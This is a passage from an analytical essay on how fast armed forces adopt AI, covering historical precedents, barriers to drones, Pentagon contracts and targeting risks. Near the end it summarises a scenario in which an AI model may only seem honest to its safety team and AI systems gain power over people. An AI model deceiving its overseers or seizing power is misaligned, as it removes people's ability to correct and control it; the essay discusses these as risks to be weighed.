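3. Today's armed forces still have the same organisational faults.
4. So rivalry will not force them to adopt AI quickly.

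The Union was late to adopt rifles, as France was with armour and the Red Army with mechanised corps, but Britain was not late to adopt radar. Threatened forces were also slower to integrate new weapons than to field them. Stalin had thousands of tanks years before his commanders could use them together.

Ukraine is the best current test, because Russia threatens its existence. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small piloted drones because they seemed too crude, but accepted them when frontline troops needed them. Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. This adoption is fast by historical standards, though the need for so many pilots also shows that AI has taken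 over little of the flying.

Organisational problems caused only some of the historical delays. Vickers could not make machine guns fast enough in 1914, and the Treasury kept the British Army short of tanks in the 1920s. Neither production capacity nor money is likely to hold back software in the United States, where Congress provided about $1 trillion for defence in 2026. The French doctrine of 1921, the divided control of Britain's naval aircraft and the Admiralty's trust in its patrols are better precedents for AI, because a rich, well-equipped armed force can still have the same problems.

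Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would follow only for uses of AI that require an armed force to reorganise. A force that is slow to rewrite its doctrine can still install new software at one headquarters within weeks.

### Eight barriers

The premise that the old faults persist needs present-day evidence. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, gives the most detailed account. He sorted the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his test case. For each group, the table gives an example and the effect he expects from a total war with an equal enemy.

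| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept drones subordinate to helicopters | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Much faster decisions |
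| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial market | More production, but missing parts and high labour costs remain |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and began operations in 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum of safety |
| Integration | Ukraine waited 15 months for promised F-16 fighters, then months more to use them consistently | Still slow and complex |
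| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan | Faster, but still a limit |

His best example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006 an Army task force flew the two together, and its commander said that this raised the mission success rate from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and an older drone, the Shadow, under one command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. It also gave overloaded pilots another machine to manage. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed.

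The Army kept the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the programme, and in 2024, after announcing the pairing's end, it was still publishing papers that praised it. A participant's account of one programme cannot show how common such failures are, and the Shadow was not an AI system. But the account describes a fault that critics of reactionary generals tend to miss. The Army accepted the new machine, fitted it into the old way of fighting and then could not admit that the arrangement had failed. Captains who knew it had failed had no good way to report it.

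Steckler concludes that total war would reduce most but not all of these barriers, and that by then it might be too late to make the changes. He extrapolates from Ukraine and the Second World War, in which the United States had two years to prepare before Pearl Harbor. His expectation fits the older cases well, because danger sped up production and orders more reliably than it produced trained commanders. It fits software less well, because several of his hardest examples concern batteries, motors and aircraft.

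### Buying from companies and copying software

Companies build AI mainly for civilian customers and then sell it to armed forces, so armies skip the years they once spent having a weapon designed. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, without having to choose between rival designs as a poorer army would have done. Buying AI that already exists clearly speeds fielding, but did not make it immediate. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for its staff, on 31 August 2026, more than a year after the contracts (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

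Companies can also restrict how the military uses their AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk for doing so with its Claude models. Less than 24 hours later, American forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations against Iran. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies instead of one to supply its most secret networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The dispute seems to have done little to slow adoption, and it is harder for any one company to restrain a buyer with eight suppliers.

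Software also needs no assembly line. Vickers would have needed months to make the extra machine guns the School of Musketry wanted, whereas the Department of War intends GenAI.mil to reach three million people. Serving that many users takes data centres, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure. Drones still need factories, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building them in the United States costs a hundred times more because American rules limit Chinese parts.

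Frequent updates speed fielding but complicate integration. Suppose each of the eight cleared companies released a new model every four months:

- 8 companies × 3 models a year = 24 models a year
- 365 days ÷ 24 ≈ one new model every 15 days

Testers would have to judge each model within a month, and a crew that had learned one model's faults might find different faults in the next. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test used models from 2025 or earlier and did not involve military tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to how current systems perform in a headquarters. The wide range is more useful, because officers cannot assume that a model reliable at one task will be reliable at another.

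### What happened with electricity

AI can help with logistics, intelligence, programming, planning and aiming weapons, so it resembles electricity more than the tank. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity to work out how such a technology changes armed forces. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses and brings its full benefit only when people change other things around it. They expected the military effects of these technologies to arrive late, because every branch has to find its own uses and train its own specialists.

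Armed forces were slow to adopt electricity. Practical generators date from 1866 and transformers from 1886, but even the leading armed forces did not make the main electrical innovations standard until shortly before the First World War, and others took until the interwar years or after 1945. The United States Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Predictions were also badly wrong. Writers in the 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy armies, but electricity changed warfare through searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of naval guns.

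Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, which has few uses. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because thirteen years for submarines is close to fifteen for naval radio, and inventors had been building submarines for decades before 1900. Any single use of electricity could spread about as quickly as a weapon. Electricity looks slow to spread when all its uses are counted together, and the same will probably be true of AI.

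How much armed forces gained from electricity depended on their country's civilian industry. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had 25 telephones, and Russia depended on imported electrical parts that the war cut off. Yet Russian submarines performed respectably, sinking eight merchant ships in the Baltic compared with fifteen sunk by British submarines. A small group of skilled engineers could build submarines, whereas electrifying an army took an electrical industry. Armed forces also had trouble keeping specialists. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month, while a similarly skilled civilian earned about $100. If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China will gain most, and weaker rivals will find it hard to catch up, however threatened they feel.

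Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI followed the same timetable as electricity, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. The estimate relies on an analogy with one case, and they warn that AI differs from electricity, partly because some AI systems can act on their own. AI also reaches offices that already have computers and networks, while electricity needed new generators and wires. Their general point that rapid progress in a technology does not mean rapid adoption is more secure than the date.

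### Orders from the top

American leaders are ordering their armed forces to use more AI, whereas British ministers in the 1930s told their army to prepare for less. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote in his department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that carrying it out "is not optional". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for removing "unnecessary barriers" and repeated the 30-day deadline for new models. AI companies, which want the contracts, are also pressing for more use. In Posen's theory, frightened civilians overcome military inertia in this way.

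The results so far are mixed. Hegseth's strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", each due to give a first demonstration within six months. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed the July deadline and said nothing about the projects' progress. The AI plan of Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, is dated 1 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the first of its four phases is about six months of cataloguing data, uses of AI and staff skills, and each phase must meet its criteria before the next begins. On that schedule the cataloguing would end in March 2027 at the earliest, fourteen months after Hegseth's order. Some of the change is in name only. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Superintelligence Office but kept the same mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames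 AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

Cataloguing data first may well be sensible, because AI trained on bad data gives bad answers. But in January the Foreign Policy Research Institute warned of the gap between orders and practice. It called enforcement the hardest problem and predicted that failure would produce "pockets of excellence" instead of a general advantage.

Pressure from above can also do harm. Stalin ordered twenty-nine mechanised corps and got formations without trucks, radios or trained drivers. A unit that could lose its exercise budget for not using AI has a strong reason to use it whether or not it helps. The Department of War told its AI office to measure both how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Use is much easier to count, but relying on it would be similar to the Admiralty's mistake in 1917, when it judged its patrols by how busy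 they were.

Supervision has not kept up with the orders. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee its responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. In May 2025 the Pentagon had also cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent. With fewer testers, weapons are fielded with fewer delays, but the military knows less about what does not work.

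### Feedback from current wars

Today's armed forces can watch AI being used in Ukraine and the Middle East, whereas interwar officers had to guess how tanks would fight. This should speed integration as well as fielding. A Ukrainian crew learns within minutes whether a drone hit its target. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and a Ukrainian company sells such guidance for $300 a drone. Ukraine also invites foreign firms to test their weapons at the front. Sullivan points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk when those weapons fail.

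An armed force can ignore the lessons of someone else's war. American Switchblade drones struggled against Russian jamming, yet they made up most of the drones in the programme that fell short of its target in 2025, at roughly $100,000 each. The lessons may also not apply to a different war. Experience with cheap drones that fly a few miles over trenches in Ukraine is of little help in planning for a war across the Pacific, just as the Red Army drew the wrong lessons from the use of a few hundred tanks in Spain.

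AI does most of its work for American forces in targeting, where errors are much harder to see. Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses AI to find military objects in images and now combines them with other intelligence. An official told reporters that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the war with Iran, American forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days:

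- 13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 strikes a day
- 342 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 7 per cent

The comparison is rough, because the 5,000 may describe the best day and one target can need several strikes. But it suggests that finding targets is no longer the main limit on an air campaign. Aircraft, bombs and human approval probably limit it more, and AI has changed those less. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success, so the growth in targets does not measure results.

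No one outside the armed forces knows how many of the targets were wrong. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012. Mistakes are hard to establish because analysts tend to see what they expect, superiors prefer reports of success, and the evidence often lies under rubble in enemy territory. Hurried use is therefore more likely, since few failures become public enough to stop it. The lack of information should also slow integration, because officers cannot improve a method without knowing when it fails. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators who discover errors may stop using the system.

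### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike a tank, AI can help write training manuals and process contracts. This difference could do the most to break the historical pattern, because planning and paperwork caused much of the delay in integrating earlier technologies.

The evidence is still thin. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot programme that uses AI to manage its procedures for classifying secrets. A memo described the old procedures as endangering the department's mission. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a team with the 101st Airborne Division that built a program to cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and a reporting task that fell from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the officer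 who leads the team, who chose which successes to report. He also relies on trained enthusiasts to carry the tools to other units, as British officers did to spread new methods in 1916.

Savings on single tasks shorten the whole process only as far as those tasks hold it up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that integrating a system takes five years, of which two go on paperwork, planning and writing doctrine and three on practice by commanders and troops. If AI cut the office work by 85 per cent, as it did for the cyber task:

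- 2 × 0.15 + 3 = 3.3 years

The force would save about a third of the time. To save much more, AI would have to shorten practice as well. One of the pace-setting projects is meant to do this with better simulations, but troops will learn bad habits from a simulated enemy if its designers misjudge the real one. AI 2027 assumes far more capable systems, which plan and persuade well enough to make their own deployment go smoothly. If such systems existed, the record of human organisations would be a poor guide to how fast they would spread. The Army's results so far do not come close to testing this.

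### Three outcomes of rivalry

People who argue about whether rivalry will speed up military AI often have different outcomes in mind. A *development race* is a contest between companies or states to build the most capable AI. *Hurried use* means putting AI into a few narrow military tasks before the armed force understands the system's faults. *Transformation* means changing the force's organisation, training and doctrine to integrate AI throughout.

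A development race is under way, driven mostly by commercial competition. Military rivalry mainly gives governments a reason not to slow it down. Hurried use has also begun, as in the Iran campaign, and accounts for nearly all of Sullivan's examples from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Evidence of transformation is scarce. A Government Accountability Office review covered ten American military and intelligence projects. According to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani news item, agencies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video, while sensors for a new infantry vehicle are still planned and the Marine Corps is testing AI agents for small units. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according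 to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The history of rifles, tanks and carriers is mostly about how armed forces reorganised around new weapons. It gives good reason to expect that the American armed forces will need many years to reorganise around AI, but much weaker reason to expect delays in the race to develop AI or in its hurried use.

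### Risks that need no transformation

A development race alone could create some of the most serious dangers. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company OpenBrain keeps its most capable models in-house and uses them to build better ones. Its safety team cannot tell whether a model has learned to be honest or only to seem so, and managers put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop. An AI system with harmful aims that emerged this way would do so in a company's data centre, before any soldier had used it. The scenario also includes the theft of a model, retaliatory cyberattacks and a military build-up around Taiwan, while armies still fight much as before. Rivalry can produce all this if governments merely believe the other side is about to gain an advantage.

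This does not make these events likely. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will develop harmful aims, and the scenario's dates have already slipped. But an army's slowness to adopt AI would not protect against such events, just as Britain's long failure to integrate carrier aircraft would not have made an accident in a weapons laboratory any less dangerous.

Hurried use has its own dangers, and it requires only one headquarters with a few trained staff. Sullivan gives the clearest example. The law of armed conflict lets a commander accept some harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and he judges this for each strike separately. Suppose he considers two civilian deaths acceptable in each of a series of similar strikes:

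- 100 strikes could kill up to 200 civilians
- 1,000 strikes could kill up to 2,000

AI that finds ten times as many targets could multiply deaths by ten, even if every strike is lawful and the infantry hasn't changed its tactics. In Gaza, AI tools raised the number of targets that Israeli forces identified from about 50 a year to 100 a day, though part of that rise must reflect the difference between quieter years and open war. AI that recommends strikes too confidently in a crisis could likewise start or widen a war, even if most of the army still uses AI only to draft emails.

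Adopting AI slowly would also delay other risks. A force that depends on AI for every supply order and radio message could collapse if an enemy corrupted the software. In one ending of AI 2027, AI systems gain power over people partly because the government has deployed them so widely. Years of delay would give testers time to find faults before the whole force relied on the systems, provided that the Pentagon still employed enough testers. But delay could also make hurried use more dangerous if troops lacked doctrine and training. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis off Yemen, an American warship captain put off installing an AI update because he was not sure how it would behave in combat. He had no doctrine or training for the system, and a captain under orders to move faster might have installed it.
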